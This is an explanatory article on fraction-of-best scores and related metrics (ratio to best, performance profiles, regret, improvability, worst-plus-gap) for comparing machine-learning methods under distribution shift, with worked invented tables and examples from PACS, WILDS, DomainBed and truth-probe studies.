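# Fraction-of-best scores for comparing learning methods under distribution shift, and the risk of choosing configurations on one split

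## Comparing learning methods when test data differ from training data

A fraction-of-best score compares machine-learning methods by counting how often each one came first. Researchers use it when they have trained many models on one kind of data, tested them on another, and want to know which training method performs most reliably under the change.

A machine-learning model learns from examples. For a classifier, each example pairs an input, such as an image, with a label, the correct answer. Researchers usually split their examples into three sets. The learning algorithm fits models to the training data. Researchers then compare the fitted models on the validation data, which were not used for fitting, and pick one. Finally, they use the test data to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new cases. If they pick a model by its test score, that score is no longer a reliable estimate,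 because the best score among many models is partly due to luck.

Before training starts, someone also has to choose a configuration, which consists of all the settings that the learning algorithm does not choose itself. These include the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model's internal numbers) and the regularisation strength (how heavily training penalises complicated solutions). A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines details such as the model's starting state and the order of the examples, so identical configurations can give quite different models. In *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets from real applications, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a tumour detector on tissue slides from some hospitals and tested it on slides from another. Its accuracy averaged 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between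 repeated runs. The standard deviation for a code-completion model in the same benchmark was 0.1 points.

The three-pile procedure assumes that one process produced all three piles. Distribution shift occurs when the data a model is tested or used on differ from its training data. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) describe this as a change in p(x, y), the probability of input x occurring with label y. The inputs may change (covariate shift), the frequency of each label may change (label shift), or the relation between inputs and labels may change, so that the same input should now get a different label (concept shift). They add that almost every real case mixes all three in unknown proportions.

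### Photographs to sketches, cities to product reviews

PACS is a collection of 9,991 images showing seven kinds of object in four styles (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch). Suppose a researcher trains a classifier on the photographs alone and tests it on the sketches. The labels keep their meaning, but the sketches lack textures such as fur, which image classifiers rely on heavily. *Dealing with the Evil Twins* (2025) reports that ordinary training on photographs gave 42% accuracy on sketches, where guessing evenly among the seven classes would give about 14%. Special methods help unevenly. *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization* (Heidari and Guo, 2025) lists methods trained on the same photographs whose accuracy on sketches ranges from 23% to 53%.

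The other case concerns probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. A linear probe for truth multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products, and treats a high total as "true". The LessWrong post *How Well Do Truth Probes Generalise?* examines whether a probe trained on statements about the locations of cities still works on the sentiment of Amazon reviews. The training statements have the form "The city of X is in Y", while each test item quotes a whole review and then states that its sentiment is positive or negative. Topic, length and format all change, and only the distinction between true and false stays the same. A probe that fails on the reviews may have learned something about geography, or about how this model handles short factual sentences, and would make a poor lie detector.

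Much smaller changes can make such a probe fail. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) lists two published results for probes trained on city statements and tested on negated ones ("The city of X is not in Y"). They are 0.75 and 0.37, where guessing gives 0.50. The lower score is below chance because the probe was picking up a signal that tends to reverse when the word "not" appears. Probes trained on both plain and negated city statements reached 0.96 and 0.99 on negated statements about translation, so the failure was at least partly due to the content of the training data.

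### Domains, and how to make tests out of them

A domain is a group of data with a common origin, such as one hospital's scans or one style of picture. In the notation of Koh and colleagues, each domain d has its own distribution P_d, the training data are a weighted mixture of these distributions, and a shift is a change in the weights. The most important case here is when the test domains had zero weight in training. A model is trained on the source distribution and tested on a different one, the target, and the two together form a source-target pair.

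Real data don't fit these labels neatly. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examined the web images used to train CLIP, a widely used model that links pictures to text. At least 7.9% of the images, some 16 million, were sketches, paintings or other renditions. CLIP did noticeably worse on renditions when trained only on natural images, so much of its earlier success on "unseen" sketches came from sketches in its training data. Most image studies start with a network already trained on a large general collection, and in them "source" refers only to the data added afterwards.

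Leave-one-domain-out evaluation is one of several ways to build tests from a benchmark with K domains. The researcher holds out one domain as the target, trains on the other K − 1 source domains together, and repeats this for every domain, which gives K tasks. Each task is one split, meaning a division of the data into training and evaluation parts. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) follows the usual procedure. It reserves 20% of each source domain for validation, does not use the target for training or for making any choices, and reports the mean over three seeds and all targets.

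The alternative is to train on a single domain and test on each of the others. Training on photographs and testing on sketches is a different problem from the reverse, so K domains give K(K − 1) ordered pairs. PACS has 12 pairs, and DomainNet, a larger collection with six styles and 345 classes, has 30. *PAPT++* (2026) uses each PACS domain in turn as the only source. Heidari and Guo use only photographs as the source, which covers three of the 12 pairs. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) uses a less common design, training on two PACS domains and testing on the other two, which gives six splits with two target scores each.

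These designs are not interchangeable, because leave-one-domain-out gives the model more variety and usually more data, and either could produce a good result. *REVELIO* (2025), a study that estimates from sensor recordings how heavily a task loads a person, separated the effect of variety from that of data size by cutting the combined sources down to the size of a single source. Training on several sources then did significantly better than training on the best single source in only one of eight comparisons, and significantly worse when the target was driving.

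The choice of training sources also matters. According to *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), adding clipart and paintings to the training data helped a lot on sketches, while adding infographics and quick doodles gave little benefit or did slight harm. Similarly, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that statements about city locations were a poorer source for training truth probes than word definitions, which cover more varied topics. A conclusion based on three pairs with the same source may therefore not hold for the other nine.

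### The table of results

Whatever its design, a large study produces a table with four axes. Each cell holds the result of training one model and testing it on one target, where s(m, c, p, r) is the score that method m reached with configuration c on source-target pair p under random seed r. In leave-one-domain-out evaluation, the source in p is a group of domains.

Three studies illustrate the range of such comparisons. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite for comparing training algorithms for images. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) compared network architectures on pairs drawn from 36 datasets. The truth-probe post compared ways of computing a probe from the activations of one language model, Llama-2-13b-chat.

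| Study | Methods | Configurations per method | Sources and targets | Runs of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 9 training algorithms | 20, drawn at random | each domain of 7 datasets held out in turn | 3 |
| Wenzel and colleagues | 9 architectures | 24 on the full training sets | 172 pairs | 1 |
| *How Well Do Truth Probes Generalise?* | 8 probe algorithms | 10 layers | 306 pairs (18 datasets) | 1 |

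What counts as a method depends on the question. Wenzel and colleagues include data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) among the configurations, but someone studying augmentation would treat it as the method and the architecture as part of the configuration.

Real tables of results are also less regular than the notation. Each method has its own configurations, since only algorithms with an extra penalty term need a setting for its strength. In DomainBed, each of the three repeats drew new configurations, data splits and starting weights, so its "seed" axis combines several sources of randomness. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did this deliberately, to find out whether one method beat another only because its random search had found a good configuration. Wenzel and colleagues trained over 31,000 networks but did not repeat runs with different seeds because of the extra computation.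 *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) scores a shared pool of candidate configurations under three seeds, then retrains the chosen ones under five.

A table like this is too large to take in by reading, since DomainBed needs at least 9 × 20 × 3 = 540 trained networks for every held-out domain. Anyone using the results must also choose one method for a target that is not in the table, before seeing how well it performs there. A single score per method is therefore appealing as a way to choose a default.

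### Why a plain average is awkward

Most of the image studies above report the mean score over all targets, but targets differ widely in difficulty. In *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, ordinary training on one of the four photo collections in the VLCS benchmark gave accuracies of 59%, 97% and 74% on the other three. Ordinary training on camera-trap pictures of wildlife from one location gave accuracies between 16% and 23% on pictures from three others.

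If every method is tested on the same targets, a target that is equally hard for all of them lowers their averages alike and doesn't change the ranking. The ranking is distorted when scores differ much more between methods on some targets than on others. In DomainBed, with configurations chosen on held-back source data, all nine algorithms scored between 97.9% and 98.1% on rotated handwritten digits, so that dataset barely affects the ranking. On DomainNet they ranged from 33.7% to 41.8%. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets, while group DRO, which gives extra weight to the domains with the largest errors, averaged 65.5%. About three quarters of that gap comes from DomainNet alone.

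A single bad target can also make an average misleading. In *REVELIO*, removing the target domain from training lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.09 on three targets and by 0.47 to 0.48 on driving, so the mean loss over the four is not representative of any of them. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

Very low scores raise the opposite problem. In Heidari and Guo's DomainNet results, switching from the weakest listed method for doodles to the best raises accuracy on doodles from 3.6% to 9.2%, a factor of about two and a half. The same switch raises accuracy on paintings from 38.3% to 45.9%, which is a smaller proportional gain but moves the average more. Whether the gain on paintings should count for more is a judgement about what matters, and anyone who ranks methods by the mean makes that judgement implicitly.

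Sometimes the scores are not in the same unit. The ten WILDS datasets are scored by accuracy, F1 (which balances missed cases against false alarms), average precision and, for predicting wealth from satellite images, a correlation coefficient. Ordinary training reached a correlation of 0.45 on the wealth task and an accuracy of 70.3% on the tumour task. Adding these scores would not be justified even after multiplying the correlation by 100, because a point of correlation is not equivalent to a point of accuracy.

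It is also not obvious how to weight the source-target pairs in the average. If every pair counts equally, a six-domain benchmark contributes 30 pairs and a four-domain benchmark 12. Wenzel and colleagues faced this problem when averaging correlations between measures of robustness, and they weighted the pairs so that each group of related datasets counted equally. They also warn against pooling raw results from easy and hard pairs, because two groups of results with different typical scores can together show a trend that neither shows alone.

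Averages are not a fair comparison when methods are tested on different target datasets. In the truth-probe study, probes differ in their training dataset as well as their algorithm. If a probe is trained on a dataset that is hard to transfer to, its average leaves out that dataset and is therefore higher, even if the probe is no better. The post's remedy is to compare two probes only on datasets that neither was trained on.

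A low target score is also not always caused by the shift. Koh and colleagues give the example of detecting wheat heads in field photographs from Europe and then from North America. Heads are harder to tell apart where wheat grows more densely, so a model trained on the new region would also be less accurate there. Where the data allow it, they therefore prefer to use the same test distribution to compare models trained with and without target data. Gardner and colleagues use the simpler difference between target and source accuracy, which does not correct for differences between tasks. For a well-tuned standard model, that difference was 1.25 points when predicting income in a new region and 34.49 points when predicting pupils' answers in new schools.

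Researchers have to decide how to summarise such a table, and a fraction-of-best score, which counts wins, is one of several options. They also have to choose a configuration to represent each method, and the source data may not show which is best. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on such statements from the fourth layer onwards. On negated versions of the statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, calling true statements false and false ones true, while probes from the middle layers transferred well. All of these layers look equally good on the source data, so a researcher who chooses using only that data could pick layer 6 and report that the method fails.

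## What a fraction-of-best score measures

To compute the score, take each setting in turn, find the method with the highest score there and credit it with a win. A method's fraction of best is its number of wins divided by the number of settings. For method j and n settings,

F_j = (1/n) × the number of settings in which j has the highest score.

If lower is better, as with error rates, the method with the lowest value wins the setting. A setting is usually one source-target pair, although some researchers count each combination of a pair with a configuration or a random seed as a separate setting. Since n, the number of settings, is the same for all methods, a crashed run counts the same as a loss.

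Here are invented accuracies, in percent, for three methods on five source-target pairs:

| Method | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Fraction of best | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 81 | 76 | 71 | 66 | 40 | 0.8 | 66.8 |
| B | 80 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 70 | 0 | 72.0 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 72 | 0.2 | 62.4 |

A has the highest accuracy on four pairs and C on one, so A's fraction of best is 0.8. B never comes first, so its fraction of best is 0, even though it is only one point behind A on the first four pairs and two points behind C on the fifth. B has the highest mean accuracy, by more than five points, because A is 32 points behind C on the fifth pair. The fraction of best counts that pair as one loss for A, and A would still score 0.8 if it had lost by a tenth of a point.

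Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues (2014) used the same score in *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?* They ran 179 classifiers on 121 datasets and reported the share of datasets on which each one had the highest accuracy, calling it the Probability of Achieving the Maximum Accuracy (PAMA). "Probability" makes sense if the aim is to predict the winner on a new dataset. Painsky (2026), in *Who is the Winning Algorithm?*, notes that a method's wins divided by the number of datasets is the maximum-likelihood estimate of its chance of winning on a new one, meaning the value that makes the observed number of wins most probable. This assumes that the datasets are independent draws from one process, which is doubtful for source-target pairs because, for example, all 12 PACS pairs come from the same four domains.

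F_j also depends on the field, the set of methods in the comparison. Without A in the table above, B would win four of the five pairs, and its score would rise from 0 to 0.8 with the same accuracies. Something similar happens with real results. Among the 179 classifiers, no version of random forest (a method that combines the votes of many decision trees) had a PAMA above 9.9%. Many of the classifiers were the same algorithm in different software, so *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (Painsky, 2025) kept only the 36 written in the programming language R, and random forest won 25.6% of the time in that smaller field. In *Automatic Machine Learning Derived from Scholarly Big Data* (2020), which ranks up to 45 algorithms, random forest was best on 18 of 121 datasets, or 15%. A fraction of best therefore means little unless the field is reported with it.

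### Ratio to best and pairwise win rate

In supercomputing research, wording similar to "fraction of best" means a ratio, and the term is not a standard name for a count of wins. *A Metric for Performance Portability* (2016) rates a program on each machine by its "achieved performance as a fraction of best observed performance". A program that does 30 units of work per second, when the best known version does 40, gets 0.75. The metric is the harmonic mean of these ratios over several machines, which gives low ratios extra weight, and it is zero if the program fails on any machine. *A Study of Performance Portability in Plasma Physics Simulations* (2024) uses the same definition.

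The equivalent in machine learning is the ratio to best, a method's score in a setting divided by the highest score any method reached there. Researchers usually average it over settings. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues call this average the Percentage of the Maximum Accuracy (PMA). In the invented table, it is 0.911 for A, 0.983 for B and 0.857 for C. B leads, as it does by the mean. PAMA and PMA can disagree on real data too. In the 2014 study, the classifier with the highest PAMA was not among the 20 with the highest PMA.

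Unlike a count of wins, a ratio depends on where the scale has its zero. On the first pair, B's accuracy is 98.8% of A's, but measured by errors, A gets 19 cases in 100 wrong and B gets 20, a ratio of 0.95. A wins either way, and a count uses only the order of the methods within each setting, so it can combine datasets with different metrics, such as accuracy and a correlation coefficient. *Better Together, in the Right Order* (2026), a study of methods for tuning software, avoids an arbitrary zero by rescaling every result so that 100% is the best configuration in the dataset's table and 0% is the median one. Because this score measures the size of the gain but not how often a method is among the best, the study also reports a "top-tier rate", the share of datasets on which a method is in the top group.

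Some ratios use a different reference. *How Well Do Truth Probes Generalise?* reports that its best probe "recovered" 92% of the accuracy on new datasets, compared with probes trained directly on those datasets. This does not mean that the probe beat its rivals on 92% of the datasets. The post also reports that 36% of its methods recovered more than 80% of the accuracy, but this figure counts methods, not settings.

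People also confuse the fraction of best with the pairwise win rate, which is the share of settings in which one method beats one particular rival. *Sequential Model-Based Ensemble Optimization* (2014) uses it, under the name "pairwise winning frequency", together with the average rank. In the invented table, A beats B on four of the five pairs, A beats C on four, and B beats C on four. Averaged over both rivals, the pairwise win rates are 0.8 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for C. B's wins over C raise its pairwise win rate, but its fraction of best is 0 because A nearly always beat it.

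The two scores can differ widely when many methods are compared. The leading random forest in the 2014 study was the best of all 179 classifiers on 12 datasets, but it beat the leading support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the widest gap between classes) on 56, lost to it on 55 and tied on 10. With only two methods and no ties, the scores are identical. The term "win rate" alone is ambiguous, since *Performance Profiles*, a documentation page for the model-comparison software evaluma, uses it for how often a model is the best of all the models compared.

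### Ties

The formula does not specify how to handle ties for the highest score. Ties are common with small test sets, and also on easy data, where several methods get everything right. A classifier tested on 20 examples can only have one of 21 accuracies, and one of the datasets in the 2014 study had only 10 examples in total.

When methods tie for best, a researcher can give each a full win, split the win between them, or give no one a win. In the last case, the researcher can either keep the tied setting in n or drop it. Papers often don't state their choice, but readers can sometimes work it out. The PAMA values of the top 20 classifiers in the 2014 study add up to about 133%, which is only possible if tied classifiers each received full credit. *Sequential Model-Based Ensemble Optimization* defines a method's rank as the number of methods, including itself, whose error is no higher than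 its own. Two methods that tie for the lowest error therefore both get rank 2, and a count of first places would give neither of them a win.

A table of real results in Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, shows how much this matters. It lists the accuracies of five classifiers on 20 datasets, to three decimals. LightGBM and XGBoost both build sequences of decision trees that correct earlier errors, and linear discriminant analysis separates the classes with a straight boundary. Fifteen datasets have a single winner and five have a tie for first place. Counting the wins under each rule gives these fractions of best:

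| Classifier | Full win for each | Win split | No win, dataset kept | Dataset dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LightGBM | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| XGBoost | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Support vector machine | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Decision tree | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

Linear discriminant analysis has the same score as the two leaders if ties earn nothing, but little more than half their score if ties earn a full win, because LightGBM and XGBoost took part in all five ties and linear discriminant analysis took part in only one. A dataset on which four of the five methods reach 100% could reasonably be dropped, since it doesn't help choose among those four, but dropping it also removes the evidence that a plain decision tree was good enough there. Splitting the win among the tied methods is probably the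 best default, because the scores then add up to 1 and each is the share of settings a method would win on average if ties were broken at random.

Rounding also creates ties. LightGBM and XGBoost have the same printed accuracy on six of the 20 datasets, but Wainer counts only three ties between them, so the other three must come from rounding. For pairwise counts, Wainer gives each method half of the ties and rounds up. A record of nine wins, eight losses and three ties therefore becomes 11 to 10, a total of 21 wins from 20 datasets.

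### A tolerance for "as good as best"

B scores 0 in the invented table because only exact first places count. One could instead count every method whose score is within some margin of the highest, but B's rank would then depend on the margin. With a margin of half a point, nothing changes and B is last. With one point, B rises to 0.8 and ties with A for first, and with two points it reaches 1.0 and is first alone. A stays at 0.8 and C at 0.2 at all three margins.

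Fernández-Delgado and colleagues introduced a relative margin for this reason. Their P95 is the share of datasets on which a classifier reaches at least 95% of the maximum accuracy, and it raises the leading random forest's score from 9.9% to 71.1%. Scores with a tolerance estimate the chance that a method is good enough rather than the chance that it wins, and they no longer add up to 1.

It is hard to say how to choose a margin. Wainer (2016), in *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets*, argues that a change in error rate of less than 1.12 percentage points is irrelevant in practice. The later paper by Wainer notes that any fixed margin is problematic because one percentage point matters little at 79% accuracy and a great deal at 98%. Going from 79% to 80% removes about one error in 21, while going from 98% to 99% removes half the errors.

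Another option is a statistical test. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (2024), which tries to find the best of many methods with few test runs, accepts any pick from a set of equally good methods, defined in two ways. The first definition includes every method within a margin ε of the top score. The second includes every method that McNemar's test cannot distinguish from the top one at a chosen significance level. McNemar's test uses only the examples that exactly one of two methods gets right, and checks whether one method has more of them than chance would explain. The second definition adapts to the amount of data, but with few test examples the test can distinguish almost no methods, so nearly all of them count as best. Wainer stresses that failing to find a significant difference does not show that two methods are equivalent.

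A threshold can also make winning harder. In *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022), which tests neural networks on 30 textbook algorithms, a model outperforms a rival if its mean score minus one standard deviation is above the rival's mean. It wins if it outperforms every rival, loses if any rival outperforms it, and otherwise ties. Only the higher-scoring model's standard deviation matters, so a model at 80 ± 1 beats one at 78 ± 5, but 80 ± 5 only ties with 78 ± 1.

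### Which configuration stands for a method

The count needs one score per method in every setting, however many configurations each method has. Suppose two methods, P and Q, share a single hyperparameter (one of the choices that make up a configuration), regularisation strength, and a researcher tries three values on two source-target pairs. The accuracies are again invented:

| | Low | Medium | High |
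| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair 1, method P | 70 | 71 | 69 |
| Pair 1, method Q | 60 | 64 | 75 |
| Pair 2, method P | 65 | 66 | 64 |
| Pair 2, method Q | 58 | 61 | 70 |

One convention counts every matched configuration as a setting. P wins four of the six settings, those with low or medium strength, so its fraction of best is 0.67. A second convention compares each method's best configuration on each pair. P then loses both pairs, 71 to 75 and 66 to 70, so its fraction of best is 0. The third convention fixes one configuration per method before the researcher looks at the target. If validation on the source data selects medium strength for P and low strength for Q, P wins both pairs and its fraction of best is 1.0.

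All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Matched counting gives the chance that P does better when someone applies the same untuned configuration, picked at random from the list, to both methods. This is useful to know about a method that people will run without tuning, but it depends on the list. Adding a "very low" strength at which P also wins both pairs would raise its score to 0.75 without any change to either method.

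Matched counting also requires configurations that correspond across methods. They do in the truth-probe study, where every probe algorithm can use the same ten layers, which would make 3,060 settings over 306 pairs. The methods in Wainer's 2016 comparison have different hyperparameters. For random forest, Wainer varied the number of input features available to each tree, and for nearest neighbours, the number k of similar examples used to choose a label. One kind of support vector machine had two hyperparameters, C (how heavily training penalises errors) and gamma (how local the influence of each example is), with five values each. No value of k corresponds to a particular C and gamma, so the score is undefined. Pairing configurations by their position in a list would produce a score, but it would depend on the order of the list.

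Taking the best configuration on each pair avoids this problem because it needs no correspondence between methods. It shows which method could do best if someone always knew the right configuration. Under distribution shift, this is oracle selection, because the choice uses labelled target data that a real user would not have. The result is an upper limit on what tuning can achieve. This limit can be useful because if a method loses even with its best configuration, better tuning within the same list won't help it.

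Comparing methods by their best scores also favours whichever method had more tries. Suppose one method has 20 configurations and another has five, and all their scores are independent draws from the same distribution. Each of the 25 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the first method's expected fraction of best is 20/25, or 0.8, even though the methods are equally good. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) proposes correcting for this by estimating each method's expected best score out of the same number n of runs. A simpler precaution is to give every method a similar number of tries. Wainer aimed for at most 24 training steps per hyperparameter search.

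Comparing methods by one selected configuration each comes closest to what a user would experience. *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (2018) formalises this convention by taking the model from each approach that did best on the development (validation) data and comparing only those two models on the test data. Painsky likewise assumes that each algorithm's result reflects its whole pipeline, including tuning, and so represents what a practitioner could achieve. A win therefore reflects both the method and the rule used to select its configuration. In the example, Q lost both pairs because the rule picked the wrong strength for it.

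This convention has two versions, and researchers should report which one they use. A researcher may fix a single configuration for the whole study, which tests a default that others could copy. Or the selection rule may choose again for each source or dataset, which tests the procedure. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues did the latter, tuning most classifiers that had adjustable parameters on one random split of each dataset. A study can also keep the learning method the same and compare only the selection rules. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, a new rule did better than ordinary source validation on five of 14 targets and worse on nine, so its fraction-of-best score between the two rules was 0.36.

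Random seeds raise a similar question. Suppose one method scores 80, 80 and 50 over three seeds and another scores 75 every time. The first method wins two out of three settings if each seed counts as a setting, but loses by 70 to 75 if the researcher averages over seeds first. Matching seeds is also less meaningful than matching layers, because seed 1 in one training algorithm may have nothing in common with seed 1 in another except the number. Averaging first is therefore safer, unless the user will train only once and wants to know which method is more likely to score higher.

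## What the score rewards, what it hides, and which other scores show it

In the invented table of methods A, B and C, the fraction of best puts A first and B last, although B has the highest mean accuracy and is never more than two points behind the winner. The score counts only which method came first in each setting, so it ignores whether the others were narrowly or badly behind. It also depends on things unrelated to a method's quality, such as which other methods were compared and how many configurations each could try. Other scores reveal these problems, but each has its own weakness.

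### Narrow and heavy defeats

Counting every method within two points of the best corrects the verdict on B, but someone has to pick the two points. A performance profile avoids the choice by showing the result for every possible margin. Dolan and Moré, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, proposed it for comparing the speed of solvers, which are programs that search for the best solution to a mathematical problem. They divide a solver's time on each problem by the fastest time any solver needed. The profile ρ(τ) is the share of problems on which this ratio is at most τ, so ρ(2) is the share that the solver finished in at most twice the fastest time. For accuracies, where higher is better, the ratio is the other way up:

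ρ_j(τ) = (1/n) × the number of settings in which (highest score in the field) / (score of j) ≤ τ.

At τ = 1 only the best method qualifies, so the left end of the curve is the fraction-of-best score. In the invented table, B's profile starts at 0 and reaches 0.8 by τ = 1.016 and 1.0 by τ = 1.029. A's starts at 0.8 and stays there until τ = 1.8, because on the fifth pair the best accuracy is 72% and A's is 40%. C's climbs slowly from 0.2 and passes A's at τ = 1.35.

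Real profiles cross too. Dolan and Moré ran four solvers on control and estimation problems, and LOQO was the fastest on about 61% of them. LOQO and MINOS each solved only about 70% within four times the fastest time. SNOPT was the fastest less often than either but eventually solved over 90%. Each of the three had the highest curve over some range of τ, so the best choice depends on how much slowness the reader will accept. According to *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026), performance profiles are still among the most widely used tools for comparing such programs.

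The evaluma documentation includes a comparison of six pretrained networks on 19 satellite imagery tasks. Three of them were each best on four tasks, so their fractions of best are identical. Of those three, Clay was within a factor of about 1.3 of the best network on every task, while a version of DINOv3 was only within a factor of about 1.8.

Researchers who want a single number sometimes take the area under the profile, with τ on a logarithmic axis that ends at the largest ratio in the table. For A, B and C the areas are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.19. If A drops out, B's area falls to 0.12, only because the axis now ends at 1.33 instead of 1.8. evaluma's documentation therefore warns against comparing areas between studies. The order of the methods is more reliable than the areas themselves. As long as no method scores zero, the area equals the logarithm of the largest ratio minus the average logarithm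 of the method's own ratios. The best scores cancel when one method's area is subtracted from another's, so the areas rank the methods in the same order as the geometric means of their raw scores.

Ratios depend on where the scale's zero is. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, which is always within a factor of two of a perfect detector's 1, so a curve that reaches 1 at τ = 2 doesn't show that a method beats chance.

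A method's regret in a setting is a difference instead of a ratio, the highest score in the field minus the method's own score. Average regret is 6.4 points for A, 1.2 for B and 10.8 for C. It always ranks methods in the same order as the mean, because each method's mean is subtracted from the same average winning score (73.2 here). It adds a meaningful zero, so B's 1.2 points are the most that a user of B could gain, on average, from always knowing which of the three methods to use. Like the mean, it requires scores in the same unit, and settings with wide gaps between methods dominate it.

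One way to handle mixed units is to express the gap as a share of the method's own error. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, a benchmark of 51 datasets for methods that learn from tables, call this improvability:

improvability = 100% × (method's error − lowest error in the field) / method's error.

If a method has a 20% error rate on a pair where the best method has 19%, matching the best would remove one twentieth of its errors, so its improvability on that pair is 5%. Lower improvability is better, and the averages over the five pairs are 10.7% for A, 4.4% for B and 27.0% for C.

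Improvability cannot exceed 100%, so it penalizes collapses only lightly. In an example from evaluma's *Distance from the Best*, two specialists each reach 96% accuracy on one half of the datasets and 55% on the other half. A steadier method scores 93% on one half and 80% on the other and is always second. The specialists have better (lower) improvability, 45.6% against 61.4%, despite lower mean accuracy, 75.5% against 86.5%. Scoring 93% instead of 96% on a dataset raises a method's improvability there by 43 points, while dropping from 80% to 55% raises it by only 11. When one method makes no errors, every other method has an improvability of 100%, whether its accuracy is 99.9% or 50%.

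TabArena's leaderboard also has a normalised score, and *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) gives its formula. The best method gets 1, and the median method and any below it get 0. With three methods and no ties, this score equals the fraction of best, so B again scores 0.

### Collapses

A loses only one win for scoring 40% on the fifth pair, which is probably the measure's most serious limitation for someone who can't check performance on the target. A method can also fail badly on some kinds of example within a single setting without the failure being visible, because the score on one test set is an average over many kinds.

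The simplest remedy is to report each method's lowest score. This is 40% for A, 65% for B and 60% for C, so A falls from first to last. But the lowest score depends on one setting, so a faulty test set can decide the comparison. It also tends to fall as a study adds settings, which makes a thorough study look worse than a small one.

Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, try to estimate the worst case on domains that nobody has tested. With N tested domains, each held out in turn, their worst-plus-gap score is

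highest error + (highest error − lowest error) / (N − 2).

The second term assumes that the tested domains come close to the true extremes. Suppose a model's errors over all possible domains range from a to b, and the lowest and highest observed errors are each within (b − a)/N of those limits. The observed gap is then at least (N − 2)/N of the full range, so (b − a)/N is at most the observed gap divided by N − 2. Adding that amount to the highest observed error gives an upper limit on b. This argument applies to one fixed model, but holding out each domain in turn produces N different models, so it motivates the term but does not guarantee the bound. With four domains, as in PACS, the score adds half the gap.

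Treating the five invented pairs as five domains gives these results:

| Method | Fraction of best | Average regret | Largest regret | Improvability | Lowest accuracy | Worst plus gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8 | 6.4 | 32 | 10.7% | 40% | 73.7 |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 2 | 4.4% | 65% | 40.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 10.8 | 21 | 27.0% | 60% | 44.0 |

Higher is better for the fraction of best and the lowest accuracy, and lower is better for the rest. B leads on every score except the fraction of best.

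To test their score, Hwang and colleagues needed far more domains than the usual benchmarks have. They made 101 by colouring handwritten digits red or green and varying how strongly colour predicted the label. Colour was a strong clue, but its link to the label in most of the training domains was reversed in the others. They defined an algorithm's true quality as its highest error on any of the 101 domains, after training on the few available to it. In all 12 versions of the experiment, worst-plus-gap agreed better than the average did with the true ranking of 14 algorithms. In one version, the average had a correlation of −0.46 with the true ranking, against 0.60 for worst-plus-gap. Worst-plus-gap picked the truly best algorithm in 25 of 36 runs, and the average did so in nine.

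On the PACS and VLCS photo collections, each expanded to 64 domains with artificial corruptions, worst-plus-gap had the higher rank correlation in all 12 comparisons, though sometimes by very little (0.918 against 0.890). On the coloured digits, the highest error alone did slightly better than the highest error plus the gap.

Hwang and colleagues also compared the true worst error of the algorithm each score selected with that of the best algorithm. On coloured pictures of cats and dogs, the selected algorithm's error was 10.1 points higher when chosen by worst-plus-gap and 39.3 points higher when chosen by the average. These are large effects, but the criterion was itself a worst case, which favours a score built from the worst observed error over an average. A user who expects ordinary targets much more often than extreme ones has less reason to give up the average.

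A quantile score is less extreme than the minimum. The 25% quantile, for example, is the score that a method exceeds in about three quarters of the settings. It ignores the very worst results, which protects it from a faulty test set but also hides rare collapses. In the invented table, the second-lowest accuracies are 66% for A, 70% for B and 60% for C, so this score hides A's collapse and ranks A above C. The choice of quantile can also change which method ranks higher. In Dolan and Moré's data, LOQO's median ratio to the fastest time was 1 and MINOS's was 2.4, but at the third quartile LOQO's ratio was 13.9 and MINOS's was 4.3. A performance profile contains all of these quantiles, since the τ at which a curve reaches 0.75 is the third quartile of the ratios.

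Common leaderboard scores have the opposite bias to a count of wins. Tschalzev and colleagues added an imaginary model to the TabArena results that ranked either first or last on each dataset. Even when it was first on more than half of them, it stayed outside the top ten on four of the five main scores. Another imaginary model, which came sixth on every dataset, ranked first by both Elo and average rank. These two scores can therefore place a method that is never the best above one that is best on most datasets and last on the rest. The exception among the five scores was the harmonic mean rank, which gives a second place half as much credit as a first and a third place a third as much.

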